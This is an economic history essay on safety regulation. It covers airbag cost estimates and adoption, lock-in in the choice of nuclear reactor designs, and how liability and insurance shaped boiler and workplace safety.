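Markups also raised the carmakers' figures. In 1979 an advocacy group, the Center for Auto Safety, released an internal government memo, with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs", that contained the companies' confidential numbers. For 400,000 cars, GM expected to spend $221 on each system and charge the buyer $581, or 2.6 times as much. NHTSA normally assumed that the buyer pays about twice the manufacturing cost, which would have made the price about $440. For 3.5 million cars, roughly as many as GM sold in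 the country in 1982, GM expected to spend only $96 on each system, which would make the price about $190 under NHTSA's assumption. So about a third of the difference between $581 and $190 came from GM's higher markup and the rest from volume.

Some of the companies' pessimism about cost may have been sincere. Engineers seldom find every way to save money on a device until they have to build it, and a company that hopes to defeat a rule has little reason to look. Companies also spread development costs over unusually few cars or years, which raised the estimated cost per car. Advocates and officials had the opposite incentive, and they tended to assume that every car would have an airbag and that engineers would keep making airbags cheaper.

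NHTSA later paid engineers to take production airbags apart and estimate the cost of every component. In 1988 they estimated that the driver's airbag in a Ford Tempo would cost $1,233 if Ford made 25,000 and $390 if it made 350,000, again in 2002 dollars. A driver's airbag cost about $251 in a 1992 Ford and about $180 in a 2000 Ford. By then a pair of airbags in an ordinary car cost less than $400, so the carmakers' average forecast had been more than two and a half times the actual cost. The government's 1976 estimates were much closer, though somewhat low for the first years of mass production. The dispute continued into the 1990s. *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports that NHTSA was still estimating $220 for a driver's airbag and the industry about $500.

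Abeles and colleagues also fitted an *experience curve*, which relates the cost of a unit to the number already made:

Y = A × X^b

Here Y is the cost of a unit, X is its place in the production sequence, A is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. For a pair of airbags, their middle estimates were A = $10,051 and b = −0.196. Each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 13%, since 2^−0.196 ≈ 0.87. The 10,000th pair costs about $1,660, the 100,000th $1,060, the millionth $670 and the ten-millionth $430.

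The curve is based on few data points and is meant only as an illustration. It also combines savings from higher production with savings from redesign. At a congressional hearing in 1979, suppliers predicted that raising production from 13,000 to 900,000 units would cut the cost of the driver's bag and inflator by 75% but the cost of the sensors by only 24%. They were roughly right about the effect of volume. The sensors became cheap later because engineers redesigned them. Most 1990 systems used three or four electromechanical sensors, while half of the 1998 systems used a single electronic one, and by 1994 one supplier could make such a sensor for about $3.

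A single price for an unbuilt device is therefore nearly useless to someone judging a proposed mandate. The companies should estimate the price at several production volumes, including the volume the mandate would create, and should show manufacturing cost separately from markup. Suppliers' quotations are a useful check, although suppliers have a reason to quote low. Once a few thousand units exist, independent engineers can take some apart to estimate what they cost to make. A government can also buy the first batch, as the US federal government did when it bought more than 5,000 Tempos with airbags from Ford before Ford offered them to the public.

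### What buyers would pay

GM offered airbags on some large cars in model years 1974 to 1976, long before any rule required them. A pair cost $225 to $315, roughly $750 to $1,050 in 2002 dollars. GM had hoped to sell 300,000 or more but sold a little over 10,000. Opponents of the mandate could treat this as proof that the public did not want airbags.

GM's sale of airbags as an option was a poor test of demand. According to a 1976 *Wall Street Journal* survey, many dealers knew little about airbags, rarely mentioned them and often talked interested customers out of them. GM replied that it had given dealers a ten-minute film, run a full-page newspaper advertisement and sold the option well below cost. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, thought the company would have charged about $100 if it had priced airbags in its usual way. The government also kept changing its plans, so GM could not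 count on the sales volume that would have brought the cost down.

Mercedes-Benz did better from 1984 by making airbags part of its reputation for engineering. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would put a driver's airbag in all its American-built cars by 1990. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon in 1971, now appeared in television commercials with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers. The table below uses the sales figures that Abeles and colleagues compiled, and a 1996 estimate by the economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston of what buyers would pay for a driver's airbag.

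| Model year | Cars with automatic belts | Cars with a driver's airbag | Cars with a passenger airbag | Average buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29% | 2% | 0% | – |
| 1990 | 65% | 25% | Under 1% | – |
| 1991 | 62% | 37% | 1% | $331 |
| 1992 | 46% | 49% | 5% | $393 |
| 1993 | 29% | 59% | 15% | $505 |
| 1994 | 11% | 81% | 56% | $512 |
| 1995 | 0% | 93% | 83% | – |
| 1997 | 0% | 99% | 99% | – |

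Half of new cars had a driver's airbag five years before Congress's deadline. By then, the average buyer would probably have paid more for an airbag (v in the adoption formula) than the cost premium (c). Mannering and Winston called the spread of airbags a rational market outcome. But the industry people Abeles and colleagues interviewed thought regulation had come first and demand second.

The interviewees were probably right about the start. The 1984 rule forced carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic belts, and many buyers wanted airbags partly because the automatic belts were awkward. High volume then lowered the cost, while advertising and familiarity raised the price people would pay. Antilock brakes give some idea of what might have happened without a mandate. No rule required them, but GM made them standard on most of its cars. By 2001, however, the share of American carmakers'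 cars that had them had leveled off below 70%, and Japanese carmakers were fitting them to only about half of the cars they sold in the United States. GM then dropped them as standard equipment on most models to save about $160 a car.

Carmakers had also warned that higher prices would reduce their sales. In 1990 the three big American companies, which had put airbags in a third of their cars, raised prices by an average of $805. Japanese companies, which had relied on the cheaper belts, raised theirs by $205. Two years later the Japanese companies were putting airbags in a slightly larger share of their cars than the Americans, so they had evidently decided that keeping prices down by leaving out airbags was a losing strategy.

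In 195 cases where a carmaker made an airbag standard, the model's annual sales rose by about 1,000 on average, while sales of all models in the sample fell by about 2,250 a year. This does not show that airbags attracted buyers, because carmakers often introduced them on redesigned models, which tend to sell better anyway, and sales of individual models varied by many thousands from year to year. But if the mandate had seriously damaged sales, there should have been some sign of it in these figures.

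Insurers expected to pay out less on cars with airbags and had campaigned for airbags since the early 1970s. Allstate ran advertisements, published the results of road tests and in 1973 offered 30% off medical and injury coverage. The discount, which applied to only part of the premium, had little effect on what people bought. Estimates at the time of the 1984 rule put the total saving on insurance at $76 to $158 over the life of a car, far less than an airbag then cost as an option. In 1988 the Texas insurer USAA added a $300 bonus for buying a car with an airbag and prizes for the people who sold those cars. Nobody has measured how much these later offers achieved. The insurers' clearest success was the State Farm case, where they had the money and legal standing to defend a rule that the agency that issued it had abandoned.

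### Lives saved, and two objections

The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that belts and airbags have prevented 425,000 deaths since federal standards required them. Frontal airbags account for about 50,000 of those through 2017. NHTSA estimates that all its vehicle standards together saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 through 2019. Simons (2024) calculates in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* that the equipment linked to those standards added an average of $2,428 to a 2019 passenger car, about 9% of its cost. Manufacturers would have installed some of that equipment without a rule.

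*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates total costs of just over $1 trillion and benefits of $17.3 trillion. Most of the benefit is the value placed on longer and healthier lives. Economic savings alone, such as avoided medical bills and lost wages, come to $3.7 trillion. This is a regulator's assessment of its own rules, but actual costs would have to be several times the estimate to exceed the benefits.

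Before the mandate, officials predicted the cost of airbags more accurately than the benefits. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It later estimated that frontal airbags prevented about 2,800 deaths in 2017. The prediction assumed that most people would go on driving unbelted, and once they began wearing belts, there were fewer deaths left for airbags to prevent. Airbags also spread slowly because people keep cars for a long time. Carnegie Mellon University (2021) cites an estimate that 13% of vehicles on American roads still had no airbags in 2010.

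The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety standards had not reduced highway deaths. He reasoned that people who feel safer drive faster or less carefully. He used the trend in accidents before the standards to predict what would have happened without them, and found that total deaths were about as high as predicted. Somewhat fewer people had died inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and there were more accidents without deaths. If he was right, belts had moved harm from car buyers to other people.

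NHTSA's usual method cannot settle whether drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks. As Kahane describes it, researchers compare crash records for cars built just before and just after a model received a device. That can show how well the device protects people in a crash, but it may miss an increase in the number of crashes. Peltzman's critics argued that his result depended heavily on how he had projected the earlier trend. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some of the offsetting behavior he described, but much too little to cancel the lives saved. State belt laws later provided a better test because they took effect at different times. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used this variation and found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government claimed. Some drivers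 may well take more risks, but the evidence is against this canceling out the lives saved.

The second objection, that airbags could kill, proved correct. Between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, mostly children and small adults sitting too close. This was partly because the federal crash test required the airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so engineers made it inflate with great force. GM had warned in the 1970s about the danger to children near the dashboard. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but early passenger airbags did more harm than good to children riding in front. From 1998 carmakers used weaker inflators, and later they added sensors that adjust the force or switch the airbag off. Nearly 90% of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998.

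The effort to make airbags cheaper later led to a failure. An employee of Takata, a large supplier, told Abeles and colleagues that the cost of a basic airbag unit had fallen from over $200 to less than $50 in fifteen years, and credited much of the drop to better inflators. Takata had by then begun to use a cheaper propellant, ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. Some of its inflators exploded and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. The explosions killed more than two dozen people in the United States and led to a recall of about 67 million inflators. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

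## Choosing before one design becomes entrenched: nuclear power reactors

Airbags became cheap once carmakers were fitting them by the million. Falling costs can also work against a safer design if its rival is built in large numbers first. Economists often cite nuclear power as an example. In the 1950s engineers were developing many kinds of reactor, but by the early 1970s most buyers wanted only one kind. There is still dispute about whether the best design won.

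### Three ways to build a reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases heat and particles called neutrons. These neutrons then split more atoms. A *moderator* slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium atoms. A *coolant* carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

| Reactor | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium |
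| Heavy-water (Canada's Candu) | Heavy water | Heavy water in separate tubes | Natural uranium |
| Gas-graphite (Britain's gas-cooled reactors) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural or slightly enriched uranium |

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water. A heavy-water reactor can therefore use uranium as it comes from the mine, while a light-water reactor needs uranium enriched in the kind of atom that splits most easily.

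After the chain reaction stops, radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat. This heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later, so the core needs cooling for days.

A light-water reactor produces a lot of heat in a small core, under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam. This stops the chain reaction, because the water is also the moderator, but the fuel can start to melt within an hour or so unless pumps bring in more water. In a Candu reactor, the moderator sits in a large, cool tank around the fuel tubes and can absorb some of the heat, which gives the operators more time. But because that moderator stays in place, the chain reaction at first speeds up when coolant boils out of the tubes, and the plant depends on fast shutdown systems to stop it.

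A gas-graphite reactor also gives its operators hours to respond, because its gas coolant cannot boil away and its hundreds of tons of graphite heat up slowly. But hot graphite reacts with air. In 1957 a fire in an air-cooled military reactor at Windscale spread radioactive iodine over northern England. The later high-temperature gas-cooled reactor uses helium, which does not react with graphite, and seals its fuel in ceramic-coated grains that hold together up to about 1,600°C. If the core is small enough, the leftover heat escapes through the reactor's walls without pumps.

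### How early buyers can tip a market

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves each time someone buys it. Buyers cannot wait, and they keep the version they bought.

Suppose a buyer values his favorite at 10 and the other design at 8, plus 0.5 for every earlier sale of the design in question. If n_A and n_B are the numbers already sold, a buyer who naturally prefers B will choose A when

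8 + 0.5 × n_A > 10 + 0.5 × n_B

which happens once A is more than four sales ahead. Say the first nine buyers split seven to two. The next buyer who prefers B would get 11.5 from A and 11 from B, so he buys A. Everyone after him does the same, and A's advantage grows with each sale.

Arthur showed that in such a market one design eventually takes all the new sales, but nobody can predict which. In this example each design has an even chance, and one gains a decisive lead after 25 sales on average. If a government buys three units of A before the market opens, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%.

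Neither design in that example is better for buyers as a whole. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a later version in which all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten sales, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth more at that point, later buyers do the same, and no one buys B. After 100 sales, buyers have received a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have received 1,750 from B.

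Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, added a second mechanism. Buyers learn how good a design is only by building it, so they never learn the worth of a design that nobody builds. Suppose a familiar reactor is worth 10 to its owner, and an untried one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. The untried reactor is worth 9 on average, so no electric utility volunteers to try it. The first utility to try it would lose 1 on average, but there is an even chance that the next 100 buyers would each gain 4, which makes their average total gain 200.

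### How light water got ahead

A submarine needs a compact engine that runs without air. Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's reactor program, chose light water for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, before engineers had finished studying all the alternatives. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but found that reactor less reliable and replaced it.

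After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American leaders wanted a civilian power station quickly, to show that their country also led in the peaceful use of the atom. According to Cowan, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, wanted to do more research first, but other officials overruled it. In 1953 the government dropped a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, and Rickover's team adapted the design for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station opened in 1957.

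Nobody had good grounds for ranking the designs. In 1954, a summary of cost studies put the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for one light-water design and 10.3 mills for a sodium-graphite reactor. Theodore Stern, who wrote the summary, warned that even this difference might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

Military orders meanwhile gave Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) more experience than any other reactor builder had. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. The two companies had also finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States.

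They then subsidized their early civilian customers through turnkey contracts, in which the builder fixes the price in advance and pays for any overrun. GE's 1963 contract for Oyster Creek in New Jersey promised electricity at 4 mills, 60% below the figure the Commission had given a year earlier. A RAND Corporation study later estimated that the two companies lost up to about $1 billion on such contracts. The American government also subsidized reactors in Europe, but only types tested in the United States. European orders in turn reassured American utilities that light water was a sound choice.

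### Whether the wrong reactor won

Cowan considers light-water reactors inferior to their rivals, mainly because heavy-water reactors performed better. By his figures, light-water reactors up to 1987 produced on average 63% of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year, while heavy-water reactors produced 73%. He also reports that Candu reactors produced electricity at about 75% of the cost of a comparable light-water plant in Illinois.

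Both comparisons have weaknesses. The load factors are not adjusted for differences in regulation, and when Cowan averages by country, light water does much better, though still not as well as heavy water. The cost figures came largely from Ontario Hydro, which ran most of the Candus and decided in 1997 to shut seven of them because they were in poor condition. American light-water plants have averaged load factors of about 90% since the early 2000s. Much of the gap in 1987 therefore reflected how well people ran the plants. Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light water inferior, because its rivals never received as much development.

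Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that early choices have lasting effects, but count the result as a market failure only if people knew, or could have found out, that a better alternative was worth its cost. They think such cases are rare because someone can usually profit by preventing them. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could spend up to 1,750 on discounts for early buyers, while the owner of A could afford only 1,450. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently by counting eleven groups of ten buyers instead of ten.) Buyers who foresaw B's improvement might also choose it from the start.

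In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) also dispute the famous examples of entrenched designs. The Dvorak typewriter keyboard was supposedly much faster than the standard one, but they found that most of the evidence for this came from Dvorak himself, including a Navy study he supervised. The VHS videocassette overtook Betamax, despite starting about two years later, because people wanted longer recordings.

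Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, replies that people usually cannot foresee how a new technology will develop, and that an early lead matters most when they cannot. His stronger example is Britain's undersized coal wagons. One study found that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until larger wagons had replaced most of the small ones. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalized the mines and railways after the Second World War.

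The history of nuclear power supports parts of both arguments. Westinghouse and GE paid to win early customers, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, but the Navy had paid for their head start. Nobody knew enough about the other designs to say that a better one was available, so by the critics' standard the light-water reactor was at worst an unlucky choice. They would add that no one can test a claim about what an abandoned technology might have become.

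Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker where governments choose the technology, and they acknowledge that less is known about such cases. Their argument also leaves out external harm. The owner of a safer reactor can charge utilities for electricity but not neighbors for the lower risk of an accident. American utilities had even less reason to pay for safety because a 1957 law capped their liability.

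Britain came closest to testing an alternative at full scale. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), although the utility that would run it had pushed for the American technology. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*, the minister responsible called the AGR "the greatest breakthrough of all time." The AGR's designers had experience with only a 30-megawatt version, while the new reactors were meant to produce about 600 megawatts each.

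Nuclear Engineering International recounts that the first station, Dungeness B, ran into one problem after another. It produced no electricity until 1983. *When Missions Fail* (2023) reports that in 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated the country's combined loss on the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde at about £33 billion in 2023 prices. Henderson made his estimate before most of the reactors had run for long, and Cowan notes that they performed very well from the mid-1980s. In 2020 seven AGR stations and one light-water station still supplied about 16% of the country's electricity, according to the National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022).

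The AGR's record is evidence against the idea that gas cooling would easily have beaten light water on cost. But three groups of companies built three different versions, so each learned little from the others, and scaling up a small prototype twentyfold would have been risky with any coolant.

Helium-cooled reactors also did poorly in the United States. The small Peach Bottom reactor, which opened in 1967, worked reasonably well. Its larger successor in Colorado, Fort St. Vrain, produced only about 15% of its potential output over its life, partly because water kept leaking into the core. Utilities ordered several even larger reactors of this type in the early 1970s but canceled them all.

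The stronger finding is that military needs and early subsidies settled the choice of reactor before anyone had compared the designs properly. The evidence that a safer but costlier design lost to a cheaper, more dangerous one is mixed. If Cowan's figures are right, heavy-water reactors lost even though they were cheaper to run. Gas-cooled reactors gave operators more time in an accident but cost more in practice, and nobody has shown that a mature gas-cooled industry would have done less harm overall.

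### What safety cost afterward

Once light water reactors had become the dominant design, making nuclear power safer mostly meant adding equipment to them. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

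The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then made plant owners install better instruments, strengthen backup cooling, improve control rooms and train operators more thoroughly. Unfinished plants were affected most, because builders had to redo completed work while interest on their loans mounted. Jessica Lovering and colleagues calculated in 2016 that the median reactor under construction at the time of the accident cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones and took more than twice as long to build.

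The accident does not explain the whole increase. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff estimated that the real cost of a kilowatt of nuclear capacity had already risen 142% between 1971 and 1978. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules caused some of that extra work, but so did poor management and unfinished designs.

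Engineers also tried to make light-water reactors more tolerant of failures. Westinghouse's AP1000 has *passive safety*, which means it relies on gravity, evaporation and natural circulation instead of powered pumps. A tank of water above the containment can help cool the reactor for three days without electricity or any action by the operators. Westinghouse expected the design to save money too, since the plant needed about half as many safety valves and 80% less safety piping. In the adoption formula's terms, the company hoped to make the cost premium, c, negative.

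The first two American AP1000s, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two more in South Carolina spent $9 billion before abandoning them. These totals don't show how much passive safety cost, because Westinghouse began building before it had finished the detailed design, and its suppliers had little recent experience. China's first four AP1000s were also late, but China has since ordered more.

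### Where the alternatives stand

Light-water reactors still make up more than four-fifths of the world's operating reactors and most of those under construction. Heavy-water reactors operate mainly in Canada and India. Britain's last advanced gas-cooled reactors are due to close by 2030.

The most advanced alternative is a helium-cooled plant at Shidaowan in China, which entered commercial service in December 2023. In tests that year, engineers cut the power to its two reactors, and both cooled down without emergency systems. But the plant produces only about 200 megawatts and has not yet proved competitive on price. China also runs a small experimental molten-salt reactor.

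Kairos Power is building a salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee, and the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in December 2025. But light water has an advantage even among new small reactors. The first small reactor under construction in Canada, at Darlington in Ontario, uses light water.

John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, considers three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the dominant technology, a change in regulation, and niche markets. He doubts that a crisis would help, because people who lose confidence in light-water reactors are more likely to give up on nuclear power than to switch designs. Regulation is an obstacle, since officials developed their licensing rules around light-water reactors. He sees more promise in niches such as industrial heat, where companies can show that a new design works before trying to sell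 it for ordinary power stations. The reactor company X-energy is trying this with the chemical maker Dow. In 2025 they applied to build four helium-cooled reactors to supply steam and electricity to a Dow plant in Texas.

### Telling whether a choice is still open

A practical test of lock-in is how large a subsidy would persuade the next buyer to choose the design that is behind. In the first numerical example, when A is five sales ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 will win a buyer who naturally prefers B. When A is 20 ahead, the same buyer needs more than 8. If the required subsidy is still small but rises with each sale, the market is not yet locked in but is heading that way. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favorite should support it at the outset, because a small subsidy later has no effect and a large one may drive out the other design.

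A rival design's chance of catching up depends on the rate of improvement as well as the size of the leader's head start. In 1982 Martin Zimmerman estimated that completing a first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. If learning slows that quickly, a few well-run projects may be enough for a rival to catch up. Catching up is much harder when the leader also has an advantage in fuel supplies, trained staff and licensing rules.

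Orders that go far beyond operating experience are a sign that buyers are committing too soon. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, but the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. In the United States, the best time to compare designs was between the decision to build Shippingport in 1953 and the rush of orders a decade later. Europe had a few more years, until France gave up its own gas-graphite reactors in 1969.

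Acting early also carries a risk, because people know least then about which design is best. *Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, finds that a very patient policymaker should support the design that is behind, that a very impatient one should support the leader, and that it can sometimes be better to wait before supporting either. While the evidence is thin, the safer course is to pay for trials of several designs at close to commercial size, publish the results, and delay large orders until the results are available. Britain chose a different reactor from everyone else, but this did not protect it from the consequences of ordering a fleet on the basis of a 30-megawatt prototype.

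## Making firms and their insurers pay for accidents: boilers and workplace injuries

American utilities in the 1960s had little financial reason to pay for a safer reactor, because their neighbors would have borne most of the cost of a large accident. Liability can correct this by raising s, the share of the harm that the firm pays for. But liability has changed designs only where victims could trace the harm to the firm and win their claims, and where the firm or its insurer had the money to pay. Where an insurer paid, it also had to charge safer firms lower premiums than careless ones.

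### What a firm with limited assets will spend

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes

x + p(x) × H

where x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H is the harm. A firm that must pay for all the harm, and can, faces exactly this sum, so it chooses the efficient level in its own interest. But if its assets, y, are smaller than H, the most it can lose is y. It minimizes x + p(x) × y instead and spends too little. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment proof*.

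Suppose a $500 device would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth fitting. But a firm with assets of $30,000 can lose no more than that in an accident, so the device would save it only $300 on average, and the firm would not buy it.

That assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the device, a firm that fits it owes nothing after an accident. The firm avoids an expected payment of $600 (2% of $30,000), which makes the device worth buying. Shavell concludes that negligence rules work better for firms with few assets. However, the courts must know which precautions to require, and they may not know this for a new technology.

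Insurance could also solve the problem. At a fair price, full cover would cost this firm $2,000 without the device and $1,000 with it. If the insurer checks for the device and prices accordingly, the firm saves $1,000 in premiums by spending $500 on the device. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the firm has no reason to fit the device, and may take less care than it did when its own money was at stake. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Shavell expects insurers to do better with equipment than with behavior, because an inspector can see a safety device more easily than judge how well a utility trains its operators.

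But the firm is unlikely to buy full cover by choice. It would pay $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $600, since $1,400 of the premium would cover harm it could never have paid for. A legislature can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold minimum assets, a remedy that Shavell (2005) examines. Either rule may shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

Scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers often have better information than government and could create better incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples on both sides. Some insurers have audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.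 Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance reduces harm only where insurers' efforts to reduce it outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

### Boilers and the insurance inspector

Early steam boilers worked at low pressure, so they seldom exploded. In the nineteenth century owners turned to high-pressure boilers, which used less fuel, and often left people who did not understand them to run them. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Deaths from explosions rose faster than the use of steam power. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 104 known explosions in the 1840s, which killed 209 people, and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710.

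Liability did little to restrain boiler owners. A boilermaker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion." Injured workers could seldom afford to sue and rarely won, and coroners' juries usually called an explosion an accident.

In 1855 manufacturers in Manchester formed an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to avoid government inspection. It refused to offer insurance, arguing that insured owners would become careless. But customers wanted insurance, and from 1859 rival companies sold it together with inspection. The association lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which was effectively insurance.

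The idea spread to the United States after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people in 1865. By then, boilers in the United States were exploding at a rate of about one every four days, according to Carrier Management (2023). Many people regarded explosions as acts of God, but a group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought regular inspection could prevent most of them. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

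Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the American business, explains how the company set its prices. Insuring a plant's two boilers for $4,000 cost $40 a year if they ran at 80 pounds per square inch, and up to $60 at higher pressures. Insurers spent about half of all premiums on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

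Early boiler insurance covered the owner's boilers, machinery and buildings. Insurers later added cover for other people's property and for the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. The insurance protected workers even before it covered their injuries. An explosion that killed workers usually wrecked the factory too, so insurers had to prevent such explosions to avoid paying for the factory. Property insurance gives insurers no such reason to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders but leave the owner's property intact.

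We cannot tell from the surviving figures how many explosions insurance prevented. Hartford's records for 1880, published the next year in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 American explosions and 259 deaths. An 1880s engineering handbook, *Steam*, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and says the yearly average had been about level for a decade. Over the same period factories were installing many more boilers, and typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The risk per boiler was therefore probably falling, but we cannot say how fast without a count of boilers.

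In Britain, boiler deaths fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year in 1881–85, even though many more boilers were in use. Private inspection may have helped. But boilermakers had also begun to rivet by machine and to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel, and an 1880 law had made it easier for injured workers to sue. Bartrip does not try to estimate how much each contributed.

A comparison of insured and uninsured boilers would not settle the matter either, because the most careful owners were the most likely to buy insurance. Independent inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870. Their only sanction was to refuse to renew a policy. The chairman of one insurance company knew of owners who kept running boilers his inspectors had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results.

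Compulsory rules could reach owners without insurance. American railroads mostly did not insure their locomotive boilers, which exploded unusually often. By 1916, Fitch had observed a noticeable drop in these explosions after federal officials took control of the boilers' design and inspection.

In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. No state had a legal code for factory boilers at the time. Massachusetts then appointed a board to write rules, which it published in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published the first edition of its national code in 1915. Insurers had spent almost fifty years learning which defects caused explosions, but owners who did not want to buy a policy did not have to apply that knowledge until a law required it.

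### The price of a worker's death

American employers around 1900 paid very little for accidents. An injured worker had to prove that his employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had known the danger when he took the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the victim had been partly at fault. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (Aldrich, 2001) cites surveys in which only about half the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) finds that families who were paid received about a year's earnings, so the average over all families was about half a year's pay.

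In 1908 Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which sharply limited these defenses for interstate railroads. A worker's death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost it about $2,000. The states went further with *workers' compensation* laws, which made employers pay fixed benefits for any injury at work, whoever was at fault. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed such laws by Aldrich's count, or 43 by Fishback and Kantor's. New Jersey's law gave a typical widow with two children payments worth about two and a half years of her husband's earnings, roughly five times what she could have expected before.

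Employers helped pass these laws. According to the economist Price Fishback, they feared large jury awards and the loss of their legal defenses, and they recovered much of the cost by paying non-union workers less. They still had an incentive to prevent accidents, because a company that had cut wages to cover the average cost of compensation saved money on every accident it avoided, as long as its premium reflected its own accident record.

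Large companies responded by guarding machines and setting up safety departments. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and the death rate fell by about two-thirds. Injury rates in manufacturing as a whole fell by 38% between 1926 and 1939. Injuries fell partly because of compensation, but also because fewer workers were new to their jobs and electric motors were replacing the dangerous belts and shafts that had carried power through factories.

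Small firms made much less progress. Aldrich explains that they paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate. Insurers had some reason for this, because a small firm's accident record is weak evidence of how safe it is. At the time, about two manufacturing workers in every thousand died on the job each year. A plant with 5,000 workers could expect ten deaths a year, enough for an insurer to notice an improvement. A shop with 20 workers could expect one death in 25 years, so a decade without one might just be luck. To reward such a shop for being safe, an insurer would have to inspect its machines, as the boiler companies did, and on a small policy that may cost more than it saves.

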